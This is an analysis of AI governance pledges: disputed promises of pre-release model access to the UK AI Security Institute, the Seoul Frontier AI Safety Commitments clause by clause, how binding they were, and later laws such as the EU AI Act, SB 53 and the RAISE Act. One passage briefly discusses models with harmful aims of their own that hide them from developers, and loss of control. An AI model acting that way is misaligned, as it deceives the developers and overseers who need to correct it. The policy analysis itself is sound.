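This is a reasonable point, but silence is weak evidence because the companies were still negotiating with AISI and had little to gain from publicly contradicting the prime minister. Participants in the debate also disagreed about whether a company has a duty to correct such a belief. One argued that nobody has to rebut what others say about them, but he accepted that a company shouldn't encourage people to think it has made a commitment and then back out when the time comes to act. That narrower rule seems fair, but applying it would require knowing why the companies kept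 quiet, which they have not explained.

The companies most likely agreed orally to cooperate on testing before release and left the details for later. If so, they made a promise, but it was so vague that they and the government could sincerely disagree about what would break it.

It is also unclear which models the promise covered. Ministers and officials usually spoke of the "next generation" without defining it. Clifford told MPs to expect models in 2024 that cost 10 to 100 times as much to train as GPT-4, which had reportedly cost about $60 million. He said most industry observers expected them that summer. Anthropic could have argued that its March 2024 models came too early, or cost too little, to count.

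This defence would be rather legalistic. Sunak said that AISI would be ready to assess the next generation "before they are deployed next year", and Anthropic's models were new frontier models released that year. The broader phrase in Donelan's written statement, "next iteration", would cover almost any successor to an existing model. The promise would also have been of little use to the government if each company could decide which of its models were important enough to test.

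Clegg's position on whether Meta owed the UK anything has some support in the testing statement, which limits each government's role to models developed in its own country. On that reading, Meta should deal with the US government, and the UK could ask the US government for the results. This would also avoid a long delay. If all ten countries and the EU each wanted two weeks with a model, and took turns, a company would have to wait about five months to release it.

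But Sunak and Donelan described promises made specifically to the UK. Sunak spoke of access "that the UK has", and Donelan said in a written statement that companies had committed to work with AISI as well as with institutes in other countries. The June deal was with the UK alone, so Clegg's argument would not help OpenAI or Anthropic. Meta preferred the American institute, but that did not mean the institute was testing Meta's models. TIME dates the institute's first agreements on pre-deployment access to August 2024, and they were with OpenAI and Anthropic.

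Politico's report does not show that all the companies had broken a promise by April 2024, even if they had promised the UK access. The OpenAI and Meta models were not out yet, so both companies could still have given AISI access, although testing in the last few days before launch would have left little time to fix anything.

The case against Anthropic is stronger because its models were already on the market. Jack Clark did not tell Politico that AISI had tested them, and his comments suggest that the two sides had not yet agreed how to test them. Anthropic's best defence is that the government had not settled the terms either, although Donelan had told MPs in December that AISI was "in a position to evaluate models now", and Google DeepMind had provided Gemini Ultra by February.

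One participant in the online debate claimed that Politico's report was "very wrong". He said he had heard privately from people at AISI, and at either OpenAI or Anthropic, that Google DeepMind was not the only company sharing models before deployment. His sources could not say more because information about unreleased models was secret. Readers cannot check this claim because it is second-hand and the sources are unnamed. But Politico also relied on unnamed sources, and Donelan's refusal to name models is compatible with both accounts.

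AISI's publications from the time do not settle the matter. Its *Fourth progress report* announced its first technical results in May 2024, from an exercise on publicly available models. In January 2025 TIME reported that AISI had tested "at least" three models before release, and named Gemini Ultra, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Of these, only Gemini Ultra came out before Politico's report. This fits Politico's account, although AISI may have tested others.

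In its May 2024 report, the Commons science committee asked the government to clear this up by saying which models AISI had tested before deployment, what it had found, whether any developer had refused to make changes, and which companies, if any, had denied access. Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs* quotes the committee as saying that refusing access would contravene "the reported agreement" at Bletchley. The press notice, carried by WiredGov, omitted the word "reported". Greg Clark went further, telling Tech Monitor that the summit had "resulted in an agreement that developers would submit new models" to AISI. The committee had questioned Clifford and Donelan at length, but it could cite no more of a written promise than anyone else could.

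The government replied in January 2025, after a change of governing party. According to Whittaker's *Governance of AI*, the government said that AISI was working with several developers but that many of the details were too commercially sensitive to publish. A year later an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI access to their latest models before release. The minister Kanishka Narayan answered that the government "does not give a running commentary on models being tested", as recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

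Commercial secrecy is a good reason to withhold details of a model before its launch, but a weaker reason to conceal, months later, whether a test took place at all. The government also had reason to stay quiet because AISI depended on the companies' goodwill and could have lost the access it had by naming a company that had refused.

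## What companies promised at Seoul

In May 2024, a few weeks after Politico's report, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to assess the risks of their frontier models before release, and to hold back any model whose risks they could not bring below a limit they chose themselves. They did not promise to show any government an unreleased model.

The text has a preamble and eight numbered paragraphs. Paragraphs I to V cover how companies manage severe risks, paragraph VI covers how they hold themselves accountable, and paragraphs VII and VIII cover what they tell outsiders.

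### Safety frameworks and signatories

Each company promised to publish a safety framework, which is a policy on severe risks, by the Paris summit. This was the only promise with a deadline. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) dates the summit to 10 and 11 February 2025. Publication would "demonstrate how they have achieved" responsible development, although a policy mainly shows what a company intends to do.

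*Emerging Practices in Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Buhl, Bucknall and Masterson, 2025) divides a framework into three parts: identifying and assessing risks, reducing them, and governance. The core of a framework is a set of what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls "if-then commitments", under which the company takes certain steps if a model reaches a certain level of capability. Writing the rules in advance means the company doesn't have to devise them when a finished model is ready to go on sale.

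The idea of such frameworks was less than a year old. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) traces it to 2023, when METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, proposed it and the first company tried it out. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks by the time of the summit, and that the Seoul text drew on them. Most of the other companies had to start from nothing.

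| Home government | Signed in May 2024 | Joined in February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
| China | Zhipu | MiniMax, 01.ai |
| South Korea | Naver, Samsung Electronics | None |
| United Arab Emirates | G42, Technology Innovation Institute | None |
| Canada | Cohere | None |
| France | Mistral AI | None |

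The last four of the 20 companies joined three days before the Paris summit, so on a literal reading they had three days to publish a framework. By METR's count, 12 of the 20 had published one by December 2025.

### The preamble's best practices

In the preamble, the companies also affirmed their commitment to eight "current best practices". They would have insiders and outsiders red-team their models, deliberately attacking them to find weaknesses that pose severe threats. They would work towards sharing information, protect unreleased weights against hackers and disloyal staff, and encourage outsiders to report flaws. They also promised to help users recognise AI-generated sound and images, to publish what their models can and cannot do, to study risks to society, and to build AI that helps with the world's greatest challenges.

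The list closely follows promises that American companies made to the US government in July 2023, which appear in the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The 2023 promises about particular models covered only models more powerful than any then on the market. The Seoul signatories' promises also cover models that match the most powerful ones.

None of the eight practices has a deadline. The signatories did not commit to reporting a model's dangers by the time people can use it, though a reader would naturally expect that. In 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the commitments, partly because it published detailed safety results for Gemini 2.5 Pro more than a month after releasing the model. Google told TIME that it was fulfilling its commitments.

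The companies reserved the right to change their approach as the science develops, as long as they publish the changes and their reasons. This is sensible in a young field, but it also means a company can relax its own rules without breaking its promise.

### Assessing risks and setting thresholds

Under paragraph I, a company assesses the risks of its frontier models "across the AI lifecycle". It must do so before deployment, but only "as appropriate" before and during training. It should consider what the model can do, the setting in which people will use it, and how well its safeguards reduce the risks of foreseeable use and misuse. It should also consider test results "as appropriate", including those from independent evaluators, its home government and other bodies the government considers suitable.

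Paragraph II says each company must set its own thresholds for when a model's risk counts as intolerable unless the company adequately mitigates it. The company must also check whether a model has crossed these thresholds and monitor how close it is to crossing them.

Companies may define a threshold by a model's capabilities, by an estimate of risk, by the strength of the safeguards, or by other factors. METR's comparison of published frameworks shows how much these thresholds can differ. OpenAI's thresholds describe what a model can do, such as give novices meaningful help in making a known biological threat. One of xAI's criteria for release instead measures how a model behaves. The model must answer fewer than one in 20 of the restricted biology and chemistry questions on an internal test. A very knowledgeable model that reliably refuses such questions would pass xAI's test but cross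 OpenAI's threshold, so OpenAI would require strong safeguards before releasing it.

The signatories also agreed that it "should be possible to assess" whether a model has crossed a threshold. The UK government's October 2023 guidance was more exacting and recommended tests specific enough that several observers with the same information would reach the same verdict. Magic, a company that builds AI for writing software, comes fairly close to that standard. One of its cyber thresholds is a tenfold fall in what an expert attacker must spend to discover unknown software flaws or break critical infrastructure. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale", and two careful observers could easily disagree about when a model reaches it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that vague wording often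 made it hard to tell whether a company had followed its framework.

The companies did not define "severe" either. Meta's framework focuses on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological weapons, while Cohere's covers malware, child sexual exploitation, discrimination and insecure code. Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, had signalled these priorities in the UK government press release on the day of signing, where he welcomed the industry's growing attention to misinformation, data security and bias.

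Under the commitments, companies should explain how they chose their thresholds and give examples of intolerable situations. They should seek input from "trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate", and align the thresholds with relevant international agreements that their home governments have joined. The next day, ministers planned shared thresholds that could have made this last clause more specific, but governments did not agree on any. Even if they had, the clause would have had little effect on Zhipu, because China did not join the plan.

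In paragraph III, companies promise to explain how they will choose and apply mitigations to keep risks within the thresholds. Their two examples are changing how a system behaves and securing unreleased weights. Training a chatbot to refuse requests addresses only part of the problem, because someone who steals the weights can remove the safeguards.

### The promise not to develop or deploy

Paragraph IV contains the promise that attracted the most attention. Companies must set out what they will do when a model reaches a risk threshold, including processes to continue developing and deploying it only if "they assess" that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. "In the extreme", they commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no mitigation can keep the risk below that level.

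Yoshua Bengio, quoted in the UK government press release, welcomed this as a promise to halt dangerous models until companies can make them safe, but said regulation would have to accompany it. Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, called the thresholds "red lines", a term that usually means limits someone else can see and enforce. Here the company itself sets the thresholds, measures the model and decides whether its safeguards are good enough.

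The promise still has some value, because a company that has published a threshold can no longer say that nobody warned it, and its staff can quote the document when arguing about a launch date. The ban on development also goes further than a ban on sales, because stopping work means giving up a model that may already have cost hundreds of millions of dollars. But the promise doesn't require the company to delete the model, and it is unclear whether engineers must stop using it for other work, which doesn't clearly count as development or deployment.

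In paragraph V, the companies promised to "continually invest" in their ability to carry out the earlier promises, but named no sum or share of spending. They also promised to monitor whether their mitigations still work, add more as needed, and contribute to and take account of best practice. In paragraph VI, they promised to keep their internal governance under review, assign responsibilities and provide "sufficient resources".

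None of this involves outsiders. By September 2026, six of the Seoul signatories had promised more. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which focuses on independent audits and also calls for an independent board-level committee to review reports on each company's controls.

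### What companies must tell outsiders

Paragraph VII requires "public transparency" about how a company carries out the first six paragraphs. The company may withhold information that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets, but only to the extent that the harm is "disproportionate to the societal benefit". A company that wants to hide how long its safety tests took, for example, has to weigh its interest in secrecy against the public's interest in knowing, although it makes that judgment itself. Even when a company withholds details from the public, it should share them "as appropriate" with trusted actors, including its home government or a body that the government appoints.

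This is weaker than what the UK government had recommended seven months earlier. Its guidance, which it presented as a set of options and not as policy, suggested that companies tell the relevant authorities when a model met a risk threshold, and again before deployment, after they had applied mitigations and reassessed the risk. The Seoul signatories did not commit to either notice, though both would have alerted officials to a dangerous model while there was still time to act.

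In paragraph VIII, companies promise to explain "how, if at all," outsiders such as governments, academics and the public help to assess a model's risks, the quality of the framework and whether the company follows it. A company that involves no outsiders can comply by saying so. The promise still has some use, because publishing that admission is embarrassing and lets journalists compare companies.

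### Who decides what is appropriate

The firm promises follow the words "They will", and many of the details follow "should". Further qualifiers narrow both.

| Paragraph | Qualifier | What the company decides |
|---|---|---|
| I | "as appropriate" | Whether to assess risks before and during training |
| I | "should also consider", "as appropriate" | Whether to take account of test results, including a government's |
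| II | "adequately mitigated" | How good the safeguards must be |
| II | "should", "as appropriate" | Whether to consult its home government about thresholds |
| IV | "if they assess" | Whether the remaining risk is below the threshold |
| IV | "In the extreme", "cannot be applied" | When to give up on a model |
| V | "as needed" | Whether to add mitigations |
| VI | "sufficient" | How many people and how much money safety work gets |
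| VII | "disproportionate" | What to keep from the public |
| VII | "should still", "as appropriate" | Which withheld details to pass to trusted actors |
| VIII | "if at all" | Whether outsiders take part |

Only Paragraph IV expressly makes the companies' own assessment decisive. Elsewhere, the companies decide because the text assigns the decision to nobody else. Governments have a say in two small matters: which other bodies' test results a company should consider, and which body may receive information on a government's behalf.

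The text had to suit a French start-up, a Korean electronics firm and a Chinese laboratory, so some loose wording was hard to avoid. But the drafters could have tied "as appropriate" to an outside event, for instance by having companies agree to share their results whenever a home government asked.

### Tests by companies, evaluators and governments

The company's own work is the only compulsory part of risk assessment. Paragraph I requires the company to "assess the risks" but uses only "should" for considering test results, even internal ones. But the company must also check whether a model has crossed the company's thresholds, which is hardly possible without testing, and it promises internal red-teaming in the preamble.

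The promises about outside evaluators are weaker. The preamble includes external red-teaming, so a company that never lets an outsider attack any of its models is ignoring part of what it signed. But it could satisfy that part by hiring a few contractors for an afternoon, even after release. Paragraph I adds only that the company should consider independent evaluators' results, as appropriate.

Companies at Seoul promised to consider the results of government testing, but not to give governments access to their models. A company that gives no access has no such results to consider, so it doesn't break the promise.

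The UK government presented the Seoul text as "building on Bletchley agreements". The Bletchley meeting was best known for the promise that companies would let AISI test their models before deployment, which Donelan had described to Parliament. All the Bletchley companies signed the Seoul text, the most detailed document that companies signed at either summit, but none of them put that promise in writing there. They may have regarded it as a separate arrangement that was still in force.

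### Home governments

A company should consult its home government (that of the country where it has its headquarters) about thresholds, consider that government's test results, and share with it information too sensitive to publish.

The US is the home government of 11 of the 20 companies. The UK helped to secure the commitments and had the best-known testing institute, but the Seoul text gives it no special status with OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta. The text therefore supports Nick Clegg's preference for dealing with the American institute more than anything the companies had agreed to at Bletchley did.

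AISI could still get involved in other ways, but the UK would depend on someone else's decision. The US government could name AISI as a suitable body under paragraph I. A company could also treat it as an independent evaluator or a trusted actor, since the text does not limit those roles to home governments.

Google is a partial exception. The UK government listed the signatory as "Google / Google DeepMind", and DeepMind has its headquarters in London. The home government is American if the signatory is Google, but British if DeepMind counts as a separate organisation, in which case AISI is the natural body for it to deal with. The companies left this open, although DeepMind is the only frontier developer for which the UK could claim to be the home government.

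The definition also means that Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.ai should share sensitive findings with the Chinese government. If one of their models proved dangerous, Britain and the US might learn of it only from the public report.

### An example: a model that can hack

Suppose a company in California is three weeks from launching a model. Its engineers have the model attack a practice copy of a corporate network, and it takes over the whole network in 14 of 20 attempts, up from two for the previous model.

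The company must assess this risk before launch (paragraph I). It should consider who will get the model and how well the safeguards work. If CAISI has tested the model, the company should also consider the results, as appropriate, but it does not have to ask CAISI to test anything.

Next, the company must compare the result with its cyber threshold (II), and the outcome depends heavily on what it wrote in its framework. In the versions METR compared in December 2025, a model reached OpenAI's "High" level if it could automate complete attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A model reached Amazon's threshold if it let a moderately skilled person discover valuable new flaws and automate attacks on them. Anthropic had not yet set a formal cyber threshold and promised to keep assessing the danger. The same 14 successes might therefore cross OpenAI's threshold, fall short of Amazon's because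 the practice network contained only known flaws, and trigger no preset response at Anthropic. The company could also argue that success on a practice network proves little because real networks have staff watching for intruders.

If the company accepts that the model has crossed the threshold, it must follow its own process (IV) and use mitigations of the kind it described (III). It might train the model to refuse to help with attacks, watch for suspicious accounts, or sell at first only to vetted security firms, but none of these is compulsory. It may launch on schedule if it judges that its mitigations bring the risk back below the threshold, but must hold the model back if it judges that no mitigations will. It may also raise the threshold, as the preamble allows, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons.

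Someone in the company must be responsible for these commitments and have enough staff to meet them (VI), but neither the board nor an auditor has to approve a model's launch. If hackers get around the safeguards after launch, the company must look for better ones (V).

The company does not have to tell anyone before launch. It must eventually explain to the public how it carried out its commitments (VII), but may leave out details that would help attackers. It should give those details to the US government, as appropriate, but has no deadline for doing so. It need not tell the UK, even if the model goes on sale there at the same time. It must also say whether outsiders took part in assessing the risks (VIII), and may answer that none did.

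A conscientious company would do much more. It might call CAISI and AISI on the day of the test, give both access to the model without safeguards, and postpone the launch until they reported back. The commitments allow this, but they would also allow a much less careful company to launch on time without telling any government anything beforehand.

### Early readings

Zach Stein-Perlman responded on the day of the announcement in *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)* (2024). Part of him thought the text was "amazing" and the best available short of every company adopting a specific policy. He was glad that Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and a Chinese company had joined. But he doubted that many people read the existing frameworks or checked whether companies followed them, and he feared that a company could publish a practically meaningless one without anybody noticing.

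He then checked which companies were already complying with each paragraph. He thought only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had anything like thresholds, and that no company gave external evaluators good access before deployment. He didn't count external red-teamers, since in his view a proper evaluation needs people skilled at drawing out everything a model can do. He called even Google's sharing of Gemini with AISI minimal, because the institute had received only a version trained to be harmless, with its safety filters on.

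Stein-Perlman also regretted two omissions. One was internal deployment, since he thought much of the danger might come from companies using their own models to develop AI. The phrase "across the AI lifecycle" arguably covers such use, and a company that took it seriously would assess a model before giving it to its engineers. But the only assessment with a set time is the one before deployment, which usually means release.

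The companies' commitments also omitted the possibility that a model has harmful aims of its own and hides them from its developers. They referred to foreseeable "use and misuse", which suggests a person giving the orders. Companies were free to include misaligned models among their severe risks or leave them out, and by December 2025 several had included them. METR found that Google DeepMind's framework covered misalignment and that xAI's and Naver's covered loss of control, while Meta's and G42's set thresholds only for cyberattacks and for biological or chemical threats.

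*What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (Belfield, 2025) examines a phrase that most commentators had passed over. Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, read paragraph I, which covers assessments before and during training, together with paragraph VII, which promises transparency. He reasoned that if companies assess a model before they train it, they could also share some of their findings then. Governments had often learned of a powerful new model only when its developer announced it.

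He proposed that companies disclose, publicly or to trusted actors:

- when training will start and end, how much computing power it will use, and where;
- what kind of data the model will learn from, for example whether it includes biological sequences;
- how capable they expect the model to be, whether it will approach a threshold, and how they will watch for surprises during training;
- how they protect the work from spies and saboteurs;
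- who will test the model, with what resources and for how many weeks.

Officials could check the answers against one another, which is part of the appeal. Computing power, the amount of data and the length of training give a rough idea of how capable a model will be, so a government would have reason to question a company that reported an enormous training run but predicted only a modest improvement. Belfield also argued that the burden would be small, because a company planning such an expensive project already has the information.

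Commercial secrecy is a more serious obstacle. Rivals could use training dates and computing power to work out when a product will appear and what it cost. For security, Belfield suggested that a company could publicly confirm that its protection is adequate and give the details only to trusted actors. For several other items, he concluded that companies must weigh the drawbacks of disclosure against the benefits, which paragraph VII already left them to do.

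His proposal goes well beyond what the companies signed, since they agreed to assessments before and during training only "as appropriate". But it would give government testers time to prepare. An institute that knows in March that a model will finish training in August can have staff and secure computers ready, and can object early if the company has allowed only a few days for testing. A US company following paragraph VII would send that notice to the US government, so AISI could plan around it only if the company or the US government passed it on.

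## How binding the pledges were

No court could have used the Bletchley or Seoul pledges to make a company share its training plans or give AISI a model. But some pledges were weaker than others. A company that had published no safety framework by the end of the Paris summit had clearly broken its pledge, while it is hard to say what would count as a government breaking the Bletchley testing statement.

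### Obligation, precision and delegation

In law, a promise is binding if whoever made it has a legal duty to keep it. But a duty is of little use if nobody can tell what it requires or rule on a breach. Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000), in *The Concept of Legalization*, therefore measure agreements in three ways:

- Obligation is the legal duty itself, which lets others judge a party's conduct under the rules and procedures of international or domestic law.
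- Precision is how clearly a rule defines what it requires, allows or forbids.
- Delegation is the authority that the parties give a third party, such as a court or an agency, to interpret and apply the rules, settle disputes or make further rules.

International agreements differ in how legally binding they are, how precise they are, and how much authority they give anyone to enforce them. An agreement can rate high on one of these measures and low on another. The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water created fairly precise legal duties but gave almost nobody authority to enforce them. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, an accord on European security, was moderately precise, but its signatories made clear that it was not a treaty. The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property rates high on all three measures.

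These scores describe only the form of a promise. Its effect may differ, since a state may ignore a treaty and a company may keep a promise it made in a press release.

Whether an agreement between states creates a legal duty depends on what they intended. Lawyers presume that a significant agreement is binding unless the states indicate otherwise, so governments that want to avoid a duty choose their words carefully. According to a US State Department manual cited by Abbott and colleagues, vague undertakings with no criteria for performance often show that the parties did not intend a legal duty.

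### How the three promises score

| Promise | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley testing statement | None: governments only "plan", in an unsigned summary | Low: no required test and no date, apart from AISI's first milestone | None: nobody can rule on whether a government did its part |
| Spoken promise of access | None that anyone has shown | Very low: the models, the timing and the kind of access are all unclear | None: AISI can test what it receives but cannot demand a model |
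| Seoul commitments | None: the companies made "voluntary commitments" | Mixed: high for the framework deadline, low for most of the rest | None: each company judges its own conduct |

The Seoul text sounds the most like a contract because the companies "undertake" and "commit" to do things. The word "voluntary" does not settle whether it is one, since contracts are voluntary too. But the text names no one to whom the companies owe anything, and it lets them change their approach if they explain why. Even arms control treaties are usually stricter, typically allowing a state to withdraw only if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk.

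The framework deadline is the only precise promise in the Seoul text, because anyone could check on that date whether a company had published a document about severe risks. The promise to "continually invest" is among the least precise. When Stein-Perlman checked which companies were already complying, he skipped paragraphs V and VI as "too meta to evaluate".

A promise can be precise and still be easy to keep. Abbott and colleagues give the example of drivers who usually do 50 miles per hour. A "drive slowly" sign may slow them down more than a limit of 55. Similarly, a company could meet the Seoul deadline with a few pages of little substance, while keeping the much vaguer promise to hold back a dangerous model could mean giving up a product.

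The pledges' vague wording matters more because no court or agency has the job of interpreting it. Domestic law has many loose standards, such as "due care", but courts gradually give them a definite meaning. Without such a body, the parties usually interpret the rules for themselves, as the Seoul companies do with "adequately mitigated".

The UK government presented the Bletchley statement as a move away from leaving judgements about safety "solely with the companies". Governments now claimed a political role in those judgements, but companies could still legally release a model whatever a government tester concluded.

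### The day after a refusal

How binding the pledges were depends on what a government could do if a company did not keep one. A company might tell AISI, four days before releasing a model, that it would not share it. Or a Seoul signatory might still have published no framework by 12 February 2025, after the Paris summit had ended.

Treaties bind states and international organisations, so a treaty could not have obliged OpenAI directly, but it could have obliged the US to make American developers submit their models for testing. If the US had failed to do so, Britain could have made a legal claim through diplomacy or a tribunal that both countries accepted, or taken proportionate countermeasures. When a text isn't binding, a government can protest and apply political pressure but has no legal claim.

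A state can also bind itself through a public statement. In 1974 the International Court of Justice ruled that France was legally bound by its announcements that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. But the court looked for an intention to be bound, which is hard to find in a "plan" that depends on each government's circumstances. The rule does not cover the chief executives at Bletchley, because they were not speaking for states.

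A contract would be the most direct way to secure access. Under English law, it would need reasonably certain terms, an intention to create legal relations and, unless the company made its promise in a formal deed, something of value from each side. Sunak's phrase about deepening the UK's privileged access is too vague to meet the first requirement. A usable contract would specify which models it covered, how many days before launch AISI would get them, and whether they would come with safeguards.

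The UK was still negotiating formal agreements just after Bletchley, and ministers have kept the details of later arrangements secret, so an enforceable agreement may exist. But courts usually award money for a broken contract, and AISI would struggle to quantify its loss from a missed test. It would want a court order granting access or delaying the launch, and would be unlikely to get one in time.

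Consumer-protection law can give a voluntary promise some legal force once a company advertises it. In the US, the Federal Trade Commission can act against claims likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their choices. It has used this power for decades against companies that broke their own privacy policies.

The EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices has a rule that fits the Seoul commitments more closely, and Britain adopted it in 2008. Under this rule, a company can mislead consumers by breaking a code of conduct it claims to follow. However, the commitment must be firm and verifiable, and the breach must be likely to affect what consumers buy. The framework deadline might be firm and verifiable enough, but a regulator would still have to show that the company had told customers about the commitment and that they cared about it. Refusing to give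 AISI a model would not mislead consumers unless the company had led them to expect a government test.

A government could also make testing a condition of buying a model. It would have to state the condition before companies bid, and under British and EU rules the condition would have to relate to the purchase. The government could therefore require a test of a model that will handle its data, but it probably could not punish a company for breaking a promise about a different product.

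The British government has more to offer as a customer than it did in 2023. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) describes two pilots in which frontier AI helped find and fix more than a thousand potential weaknesses in government systems. The government plans to expand the work. But a government that depends on a model for its defences would find it harder to stop buying from the developer.

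Damage to a company's reputation was the only sanction that could work within days. In May 2024, Greg Clark's committee wanted the next government to name any developer that did not submit its models for testing, according to WiredGov. Naming developers needs no new law, but the government must be willing to publish what it knows. Outsiders could see which companies had missed the framework deadline, but only the company and the government would know about a refusal of access. Ministers declined to say which models AISI had tested, and so gave up most of the pressure that publicity could have applied.

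### Whether soft promises lead to law

Critics of voluntary pledges argue that companies will keep them only while it is convenient, and that the least careful companies will be the first to ignore them. A pledge may even do harm if it gives governments an excuse not to legislate. Donelan used the Bletchley agreement in much this way when MPs asked her about a law. A Computer Weekly reporter later asked her department when it would push for mandatory rules, given the reported problems with access, and it answered that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves" (*AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*).

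Supporters reply that non-binding pledges prepare the way for law. In *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, Abbott and Snidal (2000) argue that governments and companies often have good reasons to prefer softer arrangements, which are easier to agree on and leave room to adjust when nobody yet knows the right rule. Both reasons applied in 2023, when few governments could test a frontier model and there was no accepted method for doing so.

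Weak international commitments have sometimes led to stronger ones. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights was explicitly aspirational, but states later turned much of it into a binding covenant. In 1985 governments agreed a treaty on the ozone layer that was binding but demanded little, and two years later they added precise duties in the Montreal Protocol. According to Abbott and colleagues, a soft commitment can also weaken a state's objections when others propose something firmer.

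International rules do not always become more binding over time. The rules on whaling stayed about as legally firm as before, and the rules on exchange rates became looser. Supporters of the summit pledges therefore need to show that laws followed and that the pledges helped bring them about.

### Three laws that followed

| Law | When it applies | Seoul promises it made into duties | Testing by a government |
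|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duties from August 2025, enforcement powers from August 2026 | Assess and reduce severe risks; protect the model from theft | Allowed but not required |
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; disclose risk assessments and the role of outsiders | Not required |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Not required |

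The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category presumed to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers must evaluate these models, including by attacking them to find weaknesses. They must also assess and reduce severe risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The rules apply to any company that puts such a model on the EU market, so they can reach American and Chinese developers.

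Unlike the Act, the European Commission's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, spells out a safety framework like the one in the Seoul commitments. Companies that sign it must decide in advance which risks they would accept, and go ahead with a model only if its risks are acceptable, much as in paragraph IV of the Seoul text. They must also report to the Commission's AI Office on the model's risks around the time of its launch. In most cases, they must bring in independent evaluators, which the Seoul commitments never clearly required. Signing is optional, but a company that does not sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

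Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can demand access to a model, test it or appoint experts to do so, and require the developer to reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict the model's sale or order its withdrawal. Fines, including for refusing access, can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers come closer than anything in the other two laws to the access that Sunak announced.

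However, the Commission does not have to test anything, and developers do not need its approval before launch. The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. A company could argue that this exemption prevents the Commission from examining an unreleased model. The Commission can therefore compel a developer to allow testing more easily after launch than before, which is the opposite of what ministers wanted at Bletchley.

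California's SB 53 follows the Seoul commitments more closely. It applies in full to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish and follow a safety framework that includes how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk. Like the Seoul signatories, they can change the framework if they publish the change and their reasons, but they must publish these within 30 days.

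By the time it releases a new frontier model, a large developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and state to what extent outside evaluators took part. The developer can state that none did, as it can under paragraph VIII of the Seoul text. It must also regularly send a state agency a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, which the Seoul text did not expressly cover.

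SB 53 forbids false or misleading statements about these risks, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. For the smallest company that the law fully covers, $1 million is at most 0.2% of annual revenue. A company might find the penalty cheaper than delaying a launch, though a lawsuit would be embarrassing. The law does not require developers to give the state access to a model.

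New York's RAISE Act ended up similar to California's law. Large developers will have to publish frameworks and follow them, and report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in most cases in California. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 also prohibited releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That ban would have made the main Seoul promise, to hold back a dangerous model, a legal duty that a court could interpret. Governor Kathy Hochul and the legislature dropped the ban from the final law. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had vetoed a bill with a similar ban in September 2024.

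The EU's AI Act is weak evidence for the supporters' argument, because the main decisions came too early for the summits to have contributed much. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow*, the European Parliament added general-purpose AI to its draft in June 2023, and the Act passed in March 2024, two months before Seoul. The pledges could have influenced the Code of Practice, which came later and has a similar structure to the Seoul text.

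California provides better evidence. In SB 53's findings, the legislature noted that major developers had voluntarily made safety frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported enough. It then made the practice compulsory for large developers. The summit was only partly responsible, since some companies had frameworks before Seoul. But it spread the practice to companies that had none, and legislators can more easily require something that much of the industry has already promised to do.

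Neither American state adopted the promise of access to unreleased models, and federal testing in the US was still voluntary in 2026. The supporters' argument therefore holds for publishing frameworks, which is a small burden on companies, but not for government testing before release.

### Britain's promised legislation

As a host of both summits, Britain was an obvious candidate to legislate early. Sunak thought binding requirements would probably be necessary, but said Britain should not "rush to regulate" a technology it did not yet fully understand. In February 2024 his government predicted that all countries would eventually want "targeted mandatory interventions" for the most capable systems, but decided that existing regulators could cope for now.

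Labour criticised this delay. Peter Kyle, then its technology spokesman, called for binding requirements after Bletchley, and the party's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies" that develop the most powerful models. After Labour won the election in July, the King's Speech, which sets out a government's plans for new laws, included a similar promise. Kyle, now technology secretary, sounded more cautious. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow*, he noted that some of the companies spent more on innovation than the whole British state and called for a "sense of humility" in dealing with them.

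The government still planned to legislate in January 2025, when it responded to the Commons science committee. According to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*, it agreed that Britain needed AI-specific legislation and promised to consult on its proposals shortly. It also planned to put AISI on a statutory footing to strengthen the institute's voluntary work with developers, though this would not necessarily have given the institute the power to demand a model from them.

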